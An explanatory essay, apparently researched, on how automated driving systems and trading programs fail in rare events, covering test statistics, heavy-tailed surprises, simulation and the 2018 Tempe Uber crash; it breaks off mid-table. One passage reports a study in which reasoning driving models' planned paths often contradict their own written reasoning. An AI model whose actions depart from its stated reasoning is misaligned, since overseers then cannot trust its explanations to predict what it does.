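# How automated drivers and traders fail in rare events, and why people fail differently

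## How automated drivers and traders work, and what is a rare event for them

An automated driving system is the sensors and software that do all the driving of a car, within stated conditions and with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran about 3,000 such cars as robotaxis in early 2026, Futurism reported. Automated trading is older. The New York Stock Exchange began to route orders by computer in the 1970s, and by 2010 programs were involved in most American share trading. Both kinds of system work well on ordinary days. Virtu Financial, a firm whose programs trade at very high speed, reported in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,278 trading days over five years. The failures that investigators have examined came on unusual days, including a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and the brief collapse of American share prices on 6 May 2010.

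### The driving system

A driverless car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras record the scene, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar maps the shapes of things with laser pulses. Software groups these signals into objects and gives each object a class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. It then uses the class and recent movement of each object to predict where it will be over the next few seconds. The class matters because a pedestrian, unlike a lorry, can turn on the spot. A planning program picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted paths, and a control program converts the plan into steering, braking and motor commands. An early mistake affects every later step because the planner's only information about the street is the list of objects.

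Each automated driving system is designed to work only in certain conditions, such as particular roads, weather, speeds and hours of the day. These conditions are called its operational design domain. The engineering society SAE International (2021), whose standard J3016 defines the industry's terms, gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. According to the law firm Sidley, draft United Nations rules would require manufacturers to describe the domain in detail, including lighting, road conditions and the other road users the car will meet.

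The limits of the domain are unclear on the road. SAE International gives another example, a motorway system that needs visible lane markings. Over a short faded stretch, it can steer by its map or by the vehicle ahead. If the markings stay faded, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. The software itself has to detect when conditions have changed enough to matter, so a limit gives no protection if the software cannot detect it.

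### When the car cannot go on

An automated car that leaves the conditions it was designed for, or in which an important part fails, performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping or pulling over. The manoeuvre ends in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. In its J3016 standard, SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 3 system may prompt a person to take over, but a level 4 system, the level robotaxi companies claim for their cars, must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Ideally the car switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help, but stopping in its lane can also qualify under J3016.

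Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thinks that stopping in a traffic lane should generally count as a failure for an automated car. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), he distinguished the condition a car can reach, given everything wrong with it, from the condition we should expect it to reach, given only the road and the parts of the vehicle outside the driving system. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, a stop in the lane is all we can expect, because no driver could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys some of the sensors, the car can still move and the shoulder may well be free, but the driving system cannot check. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but Smith would still count it as a failure because the problem lies in the driving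 system itself.

The main argument for this is that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given car can reach, then every car that manages to stop has reached it. Level 4 would then mean only that a car can stop, and level 3 would disappear. This argument is hard to rebut. Smith concedes that in practice nobody can draw a clean line between the driving system and the rest of the car. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Another objection is that a human driver blinded by the deer would also stop in the lane. Smith replies that engineers can fit backup sensors to a car, whereas nobody can redesign people.

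A minimum of this kind rewards a car for moving out of the lane, but a car that senses its surroundings poorly can do more harm by moving than by standing still. Smith's scheme allows for this, since a damaged car should still do whatever is safest, and only the label changes. The United Nations proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* instead lists stopping in the lane as a possible end state, alongside stopping on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. The question became practical in December 2025, when robotaxis stood still in San Francisco intersections during a power cut. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argued that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, is arguably level 3.

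Remote assistance staff advise a driverless car from a distance when it sends a request for help, but they don't steer it. In SAE International's example, a car stops because an object ahead looks too large to drive over. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. Staff can also supply a new path around road works. According to a company post that Futurism quoted, Waymo had around 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026. That is about one for every forty cars. The software can use or reject their advice.

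Companies differ in whether their remote staff can drive a car or only advise it. Tesla's staff can take control and drive at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Some of Waymo's staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but the company told Markey it had never used this power on the road outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good safety record is due to the software and how much to the staff.

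The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, regards asking for help as a sound feature, because any useful machine of this kind will meet novel situations. He worries about machines that fail to ask, machines that cannot stay safe while they wait, and remote workers who give bad advice. Several companies design their cars to pull over when the connection fails or lags too much, which works only if the car can reach the roadside unaided. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

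### The order book and the programs that use it

A trading program's input is data, above all the order book, the exchange's list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest any seller will accept. For a heavily traded share, the two are very close. A snapshot of Microsoft's book in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) has a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069, a gap of seven-tenths of a cent.

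In an invented example, a share has offers to buy at three prices and offers to sell at three prices. A seller then sends an order to sell 800 shares at once, at whatever price is available.

| Offer | Price | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.10 | 500 | 500 |
| Sell | $20.04 | 400 | 400 |
| Sell | $20.02 | 300 | 300 |
| Buy | $20.00 | 300 | 0 |
| Buy | $19.98 | 200 | 0 |
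| Buy | $19.90 | 500 | 200 |

The exchange matches the order with the highest buy price first. The seller gets $20.00 for 300 shares, $19.98 for the next 200 and $19.90 for the last 300, an average of just under $19.96. Traders call this walking the book. The sale lowers the bid by ten cents, or half a per cent, and widens the gap between bid and ask from two cents to twelve, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. An order to sell 1,200 shares would have used up every buy offer and left 200 shares unsold. If the seller had set a minimum price, those 200 would wait in the book as a new sell offer. Otherwise, they would go to the next buyer to arrive, at that buyer's price.

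Liquidity is the ease of buying or selling immediately without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues follow the economist Albert Kyle in dividing it into a narrow gap between buying and selling prices, a large quantity available near the current price, and a quick recovery after a shock. In the example, the 800-share order widened the gap and reduced the quantity. The recovery depends on how fast new buyers arrive.

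Many of those buyers are market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. Before the large order, a market maker could buy at $20.00, sell at $20.02 and keep two cents a share. It risks holding unwanted shares while their price falls, and trading with people who know more about the shares than it does. Both risks grow when prices drop quickly, and a market maker can avoid them by offering worse prices or withdrawing its offers.

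An execution algorithm trades for the investor on the other side, such as a pension fund with 80,000 shares to sell. It splits the large order into small ones and sends them to the market by a rule, such as a fixed number of shares a minute or a fixed fraction of recent trading volume. Each rule uses some facts about the market and leaves out others. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade at very high speed for the firm's own account and hold positions briefly. Many act as market makers.

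Trading also has fallback manoeuvres. A program can cancel its orders and stop, and an exchange can halt everyone with a circuit breaker, a rule that suspends trading after a large or sudden price move. When a program stops, the firm still holds whatever shares it had, and other traders lose liquidity they relied on, much as a stopped car blocks the vehicles behind it.

### What counts as rare

A rare event is a situation of low probability. It is also called a tail event, after the thin end, or tail, of a probability distribution, the curve that shows how likely each outcome is. How much a system's good record reveals about such events is a statistical question. For designers, the more important question is why the system has no good response ready, and there are three quite different reasons.

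Sometimes nobody foresaw the situation, so nobody could write a rule or a test for it, and the system has only its general abilities to rely on. In other cases the designers foresaw the situation but judged it too rare to be worth handling. For example, a trading firm may know that a share can lose a tenth of its value within a minute but not prepare for it, because the precaution would cost money on every ordinary day. Since the firm made a deliberate decision, people can ask afterwards whether it was reasonable.

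An event can also be rare because a familiar failure happens on an unfamiliar scale. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) told American senators that Waymo had designed its cars for the failure of individual traffic lights but had not considered the effect of many failing together. A year before the San Francisco power cut, a federal advisory committee had warned of almost exactly this combination of dead signals and slow communication between cars and their human advisers. A company's claim that an event was unforeseen therefore deserves some suspicion, because others may have foreseen it.

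Engineers also distinguish surprises from outside the system, such as fog or a sudden wave of selling, from faults within it, such as a dead radar unit or a programming error. Designers can install a spare part to guard against a fault. The distinction is useful, but an outside event can cause a fault, as Smith's deer does. J3016 also leaves a gap, because it ties the fallback manoeuvre to a malfunction or an exit from the domain. A car can misread what is in front of it even when all its parts work and the street is well inside its domain, and then neither trigger applies.

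Such misreadings become more likely under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained on and those it now meets. A rare event can happen without any shift. For example, a deer on the road is as unusual this year as it was last year. But if electric scooters fill a city after the training data were collected, ordinary traffic has changed, even though it may still fit the system's written domain exactly.

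Software must produce some output even then. Consider a classifier, the program that gives objects their class, with three classes to choose from: car, cyclist and pedestrian. For each image it computes a raw score *z* for every class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a boat has fallen off a trailer, the classifier might score it 2 for car, 1 for cyclist and 0 for pedestrian. The formula turns those scores into 67%, 24% and 9%. The three figures always add up to 100%, whatever is in the picture, because the formula has no option for "none of these". Designers can add a class for unknown objects, or an alarm for low confidence. This helps, but a strange input can also produce a high score, and then the alarm does not go off. Someone must also decide in advance what the car should do about an unknown object. At 40 miles an hour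 the car travels about 18 metres every second, so sending no new command also has consequences. Similarly, if a market maker's program stops computing, its old offers stay in the book, and other traders can take them until somebody cancels them.

People also face unprecedented situations, and regulators have made human performance the standard for automated drivers. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars, which require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Smith is doubtful about emergencies, in which firefighters and police officers combine training with improvisation, while driverless cars may stop or move at the wrong time. Settling whether this holds in general requires examining particular failures to see what the car or program did when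 events went beyond its designers' plans, and asking whether a person in its place would have done otherwise.

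## Why a good average record says little about rare events

A long record without accidents is good evidence that a system can avoid common accidents, but much weaker evidence that it can avoid rare ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a driverless car has some unknown probability *p* of killing someone in any given mile. The probability of a mile without a death is 1 − *p*, so the probability of *n* such miles in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). Statisticians then look for the highest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

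e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* miles without a death, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the death rate at about 3/*n* per mile. A car with a death rate above that bound would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the clean record alone cannot show that.

In 2025, 1.10 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles from the 2013 rate of 1.09 in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation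 RAND. The two estimates are close only because the death rate has returned to about its 2013 level after reaching 1.38 in 2021, when 217 million miles would have been enough.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. A fleet of 3,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's in early 2026, would take five months at the same pace, so the distance is now feasible. But it is a minimum, enough only if nobody dies. After one death, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet must drive about 430 million miles in total, even if the death was bad luck.

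More precise questions take far more driving to answer. To measure a death rate to within 20%, a company would have to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 13 years for the 3,000 cars. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles (about 17 years) if it were 20% safer, and 215 billion miles (about 330 years) if it were only 5% safer. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of these cars accurately until a great many of them are already on the road.

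Companies can compare their ordinary crash rates with people's years before they can compare deaths, because ordinary crashes are more common. Americans report about 190 crashes and 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash, or 3.9 million without an injury, would match the human record. A low rate of minor crashes is some evidence about fatal ones, to the extent that the same mistakes cause both, but it is no evidence about a fatal mistake that the car makes only in a situation it hasn't yet encountered.

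The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes while the miles add up, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But robotaxi companies update their software and move into new cities. Under a strict reading of the assumption, each update sets the count back to zero. Most of the old miles still count under a looser reading, but the argument then depends on the engineers' judgement that the update did no harm.

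Counting miles is misleading for events that affect a whole fleet at once. Three thousand cars that spend a year in ten cities without an earthquake or power cut drive a huge number of miles, but they provide only ten city-years of evidence about how often such events happen. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3 events per city per year, or about one per city every three years.

The same arithmetic applies to trading. Virtu lost money on one day out of 1,278. If none of those days was ruinous, the upper bound on the chance of a ruinous day is 3/1,278, or about one in 426. With about 252 trading days in a year, the record does not rule out an average of one ruinous day every 20 months.

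### Ten thousand kinds of surprise

The rule of three treats every death as the same kind of event, but engineers who want to prevent deaths have to deal with many different situations. In an invented example, city traffic contains 10,000 kinds of surprise, such as a sofa in the road or a cyclist carrying a mirror. A fleet meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. Each kind looks too rare to bother with, but the fleet meets a surprise of some kind every 10,000 miles on average, a distance that 3,000 cars at 25 miles an hour cover in eight minutes.

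Suppose engineers fix each kind for good the first time a car meets it. The chance that a given kind has not appeared after 100 million miles is e^(−1), or 37%, so about 3,700 kinds remain, and the fleet meets one of them about every 27,000 miles. After 200 million miles, about 1,350 remain, and the fleet meets one about every 74,000 miles.

This is a heavy tail, a distribution in which unusual events are each improbable but together common enough to matter. Real tails are probably worse, because some surprises are much rarer than others. If the example also included a million kinds of surprise that the fleet met only once per 10 billion miles each, these together would also turn up once every 10,000 miles at the start.

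| Miles driven | Kinds unseen, of 10,000 | Miles between meetings with them | Rarer kinds unseen, of 1,000,000 | Miles between meetings with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 3,700 | 27,000 | 990,000 | 10,100 |
| 200 million | 1,350 | 74,000 | 980,000 | 10,200 |
| 500 million | 67 | 1.5 million | 951,000 | 10,500 |

After 500 million miles, the engineers have fixed almost all of the original 10,000 kinds of surprise. The rarer kinds still appear almost as often as on the first day. Nearly every surprise is now of a kind that the fleet will not meet again for billions of miles, so fixing it does little good.

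A company can use its own logs to estimate how often a new kind of surprise will appear. It divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the miles driven, a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed out of wartime code-breaking. With the original 10,000 kinds alone, about 3,700 appear exactly once in the first 100 million miles, which correctly gives one new kind every 27,000 miles. But somebody has to decide whether two events are of the same kind, and the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the next new kind will be.

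Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, thinks real driving has a tail of this sort and compares it to a lottery. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so someone who studied a million tickets to learn what they pay would almost certainly miss the most important outcome. Severe crashes are missing from driving data for the same reason.

Many of his examples consist entirely of ordinary things. In one, a person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign up, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination, and the number of possible combinations is practically unlimited.

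Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of it and retraining the software. Koopman expects slow gains from this, partly because there are too many cases and partly because the retraining may fail. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects this failed because of end-to-end learning, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into driving decisions. Such a network can be quick to build, but if it learns a wrong behavior, engineers may struggle to find the training data that would correct it.

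Koopman's definition of an edge case is less convincing. He counts anything that the training data underrepresent, and if a car with no broken parts makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. This usefully stops companies from excusing a failure as a freak event. But it also attributes every such mistake to rarity, when a car might drive badly in a situation it has met many times.

### Why training on more miles teaches slowly

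Neural networks learn slowly from rare events. A training program repeatedly makes small corrections to the network's settings. It works out which correction would improve the output on each example, then applies the average over many examples. Corrections from ordinary traffic contain almost no information about avoiding a crash, but their random variation adds noise to the average. The amount of data a network needs therefore rises steeply as the events that matter become rarer, which Liu and Feng (2022) call the curse of rarity in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

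Suppose that one training example in a million is a near miss and always gives a correction of +1, while each ordinary example gives +1 or −1 at random. In a batch of a million examples, the ordinary corrections typically add up to about 1,000 in one direction or the other, while the near miss adds only 1. It would take about a trillion examples for the near-miss corrections to add up to as much as the ordinary ones.

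Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If one example in a million matters, the corrections from training on every example have at least a million times the variance they would have if the program ignored the ordinary ones. The proof assumes that corrections are as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones, which Liu and Feng think is most realistic early in training.

One remedy is to train the network mainly on the examples that matter, but someone has to identify them. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses how to avoid a crash. Even a recording of a crash may begin with uneventful driving from which the network learns nothing.

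### Why price history has the same gap

Financial records go back much further than driving records, but they contain few crises. *Tails of the unexpected* (Haldane and Nelson, 2012), a Bank of England paper, compares share prices going back to 1693 with the normal distribution, the bell curve behind many standard models in finance. Under the bell curve, a monthly fall of three standard deviations, or three times the usual variation, would happen about once every 64 years, but in the records it happens about once every 8 years.

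On a bell curve, a fall of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than a fall of three. Many real quantities are closer to a power law, in which the probability of a fall larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. If α is 3, a fall twice as large is only eight times rarer. A few years of calm prices may fit both curves equally well, even though the curves differ more and more for larger falls.

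Haldane and Nelson attribute the extra crises mainly to interaction between traders. The bell curve describes the sum of many independent influences, but traders watch each other, and one trader's sale can prompt another's. This interaction also limits what a program can learn from the past. If a large fall happens once every 8 years on average, 20 years of prices contain only two or three, each with its own cause and its own mix of traders. When the program starts trading, it changes the mix of traders again. Unlike deer on a road, which don't behave differently because engineers have studied them, a market can change when thousands of programs have learned from the same history.

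Using historical data instead of the bell curve solves only part of the problem. Many banks limit their risk using value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed only, say, 1% of the time. For an imaginary portfolio of all the world's shares, Haldane and Nelson calculated a value at risk of $6 trillion from the bell curve and $7.8 trillion from the actual data. But value at risk does not measure how large losses beyond that threshold can be, and the expected loss in the worst 1% of cases was $18.4 trillion. In May 2012 JP Morgan announced losses of $2 billion on a portfolio whose value at risk it had reported as $67 million at the 5% level.

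They propose relying less on estimates of the tail. They recommend simple limits and structural barriers, like firebreaks in a forest, because a finely tuned rule is more likely to fail when its assumptions are wrong. They also hope for better models, noting that four-day weather forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were 30 years earlier. But economists have no laws of trader behavior comparable to the physical laws that meteorologists use.

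### Collecting rare scenes on purpose

If ordinary driving data contain too few surprises, engineers can search for more. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its driving logs. Waymo used written rules and an AI model that handles both images and text to pick out scenes in eleven categories, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture in the road. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, this method selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original miles. The released dataset has 4,021 clips of about 20 seconds each.

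A rare scene can have several good responses, so matching the recorded driver does not by itself earn a program points. Instead, raters gave each of three possible paths for the next five seconds a score from 0 to 10, and a program does well if its planned path is close to one they rated highly. However, the recording does not change in response to the plan, so if a program brakes too late in one of these clips, the test does not show how it would handle what happens next.

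With such a search, engineers no longer have to train or test on thousands of dull miles for each interesting one. But the search cannot find events the cars have not met. In the example with 10,000 kinds of surprise, 6.39 million miles would include only about 620 of those kinds. The search is also best at finding scenes that somebody thought to describe, although Waymo's staff added some scenes by hand.

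*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training on selected scenes improves driving software. The team selected 20,000 clips from the logs of Motional, a robotaxi company. An AI model rated the difficulty of each scene from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those that scored 5 or more and accepted 82%. An odd sight counted only if it made the car do something different, such as brake or change lanes. The team added explanations of where things were, why the car acted as it did and what the alternatives would have risked. Driving models trained on these explanations planned better, even with their written output switched off. The test clips came from the same collection as the training clips, so the improvement was measured only on new examples of the kinds of scene that the search could find.

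A car might handle scenes that no search has found by reasoning about them. Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, and could in principle apply general knowledge to situations they have never encountered. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, using KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenes they recorded over two years. It includes accidents, bad weather, road closures and construction zones, a recurring weakness of robotaxis. Three of the four models that reason in words planned better than all three conventional models. The best averaged 5.06 on the researchers' score, against 3.52 for the best conventional model. Most averages still fell in the range for plans that ignore an instruction or get the speed wrong.

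Wagner and colleagues then compared the steering and speed changes in the written reasoning with those in the planned path. In one scene, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, but it then planned to go straight at the same speed. Across ten models, the plan departed from the reasoning in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. The model with the best plans fully followed its reasoning in only 14% of scenes.

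The written reasoning was usually better than the planned path. Having a simple program carry out the written actions typically improved the path, while garbling the reasoning into nonsense changed the planned paths only a little. The comparison is strict, since departing from one written action counts as an inconsistency even if the model carried out the others. Some of the ten models are also general-purpose and were not trained to drive, but the models built for driving were no more consistent. An engineer who reads a sensible explanation of a strange scene therefore cannot assume that the car will act on it.

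### What simulation adds

Simulation can produce scenes that no car has met, as often as engineers like and without danger to anyone. Kalra and Paddock recommended it for this reason, along with other methods to supplement road tests. Suppose that a lorry swerves into a car's lane once every million miles, and that the car fails to avoid it 1% of the time. That makes one crash per 100 million miles, so a real fleet would need to drive 10 billion miles to record 100 crashes. A simulator can produce the same 100 crashes by running 10,000 swerves. Engineers then multiply the 1% failure rate by how often swerves happen on real roads to get the crash rate per mile.

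This is a simple case of importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. The correction needs a good estimate of how often those conditions really occur. If lorries actually swerve every 100,000 miles rather than every million, the calculated crash rate is ten times too low. Liu and Feng add that the method can become very imprecise as the number of variables grows, so most applications to driving have used simple scenes. The method also tests only the dangers that someone thought to simulate.

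Simulated tests can also make driving software look worse or better than it is. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the existing methods and found both kinds of error. One tool produced 192 accidents, but other simulated vehicles were at fault in 151 of them. Another produced 52 accidents, but these covered only four distinct situations. A car can also pass a test by luck. If two cars approach a junction at the same speed but start far enough apart, they will miss each other even if the software under test ignores the other car.

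### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Li and colleagues designed their tests to avoid these errors. In each test, the car has to cross or join the path of another car that has priority, and a third vehicle is stopped farther ahead. They used the car's acceleration and braking to work out the smallest gaps at which it could still go first safely. They then varied the distance to the approaching car and the room before the stopped vehicle. Larger gaps make the task easier because any way of driving that is safe with smaller gaps is also safe with larger ones.

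Researchers tested eight openly available autopilots in simulated merges, lane changes, and intersections with yield signs or traffic lights. Four of them (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) have separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning, and the other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end AI systems.

In most of the failures, the autopilot went first when the gap was slightly too small. Transfuser failed this way in 71.5% of its test cases at yield signs. Such failures are serious, but an engineer would expect them near the limit and can look for them there. Five of the eight autopilots also crashed or broke a safety rule in cases easier than ones they had passed.

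| Autopilot | Design | Failures in easier cases, as a share of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | Lane change, 3.9% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merge, 1.7%; lane change, 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end | Traffic lights, 7.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | Merge, 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merge, 4.9% |

These percentages are small, but they undermine the usual logic of testing. Engineers load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and conclude that it will also hold lighter loads. Testing an autopilot only on the hardest cases relies on the same reasoning, which failed for these five systems because passing a hard case did not guarantee passing an easier one. Each easier case would need its own test, and there are far too many to test them all.

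The software is "unpredictable" in the sense that engineers cannot infer from its success in one situation what it will do in a similar, easier one, even though it may do the same thing every time it meets exactly the same situation. A change that should make no difference can also alter the result. LMDrive merged ahead of an approaching car that was 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, 45 metres away, LMDrive stopped and waited for both to pass, although the original gap had not changed. Waiting did no harm in that test.

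The scenes were ordinary, with a junction, one approaching car and one stationary car. A person would see nothing rare in them, but for a neural network an unlucky combination of ordinary distances and speeds may be enough to make a rare event. A search for strange objects or unusual weather would not find such a combination.

Li and colleagues did not test commercial robotaxis, whose makers have far more data and do much more testing, so the failure rates do not apply to them. But a robotaxi company that relies on its hardest tests faces the same problem of inference, because it still has to show that its software is consistent enough that passing those tests means it can handle easier cases. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots for this kind of consistency from the start, because they see no way to get strong guarantees by testing current ones.

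## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software could not classify

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated car. The scene, with one car and one person on a dry road with street lighting, was about as ordinary as the simulated junctions in Li and colleagues' tests.

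Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The software did all the driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. No sensor failed, and the car was on a mapped test route at a speed Uber allowed, so neither J3016 trigger for a fallback manoeuvre applied.

### The last six seconds

The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

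| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane | None |
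| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency detected, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

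Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit her.

### How the software lost her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from a goal and a tracking history, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The goal depended on how the software labelled the object. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, because its design did not account for jaywalking. It could still project these pedestrians' paths from their past movement, but only while their labels stayed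 the same.

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose a person walks across a road at 1.4 metres a second. After one second, the recorded positions show 1.4 metres of sideways movement. If the label changes at that moment, the software uses only the latest position, which isn't enough to calculate the person's direction.

After most changes of label, the software treated Herzberg as a new object that was standing still. When it labeled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build a short tracking history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane rather than cross the road.

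Both design choices make some sense on an ordinary road. A car that expected everyone near the kerb to step out would keep braking for people who did not intend to cross. Discarding the history can also prevent errors, because a changed label may mean that the sensors have picked up a different object, and combining the two objects' positions would record a movement that never happened. But for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, past movement was the only clue to where she was going, and the software discarded it each time her label changed.

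*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the crash to show how hard it is to locate a fault in driving software. The software predicted the pedestrian's path incorrectly, but the error could have begun in the prediction program or in the labels it received. The distinction matters less for preventing such a crash, because labels will sometimes be wrong, and a prediction program that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions could have calculated her sideways movement even with wrong labels.

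*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) attributes the crash partly to a poor trade-off between accuracy and speed, in which the car could not resolve conflicting sensor readings in time to brake. That description fits only loosely, since every label after the first came from the lidar. The car also did not need to identify the object before braking, because it should slow down for anything moving into its lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that classification and tracking were also intermittent just before the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco.

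### What one second cost

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second, but the car gave her no alert. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after the second had passed, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because it never braked hard just to make a crash less severe.

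Uber told investigators it added the wait because it was worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for something that isn't there can cause a crash behind it. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. These collisions show that the danger from behind was real, though the NTSB did not link them to false alarms.

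During the one-second wait, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph and travelled about 18.7 metres. It covered another 3.6 metres in the last 0.2 seconds before impact. It was therefore about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the wait began, and it covered 84% of that distance during the wait.

The distance a car needs to stop is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. Police found that this car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². From 43.2 mph, which is 19.3 metres a second:

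19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 20.7 metres

Full braking at the start of the wait would have stopped the car about 1.6 metres short of her, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment to build up pressure, and the car travelled 1.9 metres every tenth of a second. Uber's software also could not brake that hard. Its maximum was 7 m/s², and it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that by increasing the braking at 5 m/s³. The car had only 1.2 seconds left.

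The same arithmetic gives the speed at the point of impact for other kinds of braking.

| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
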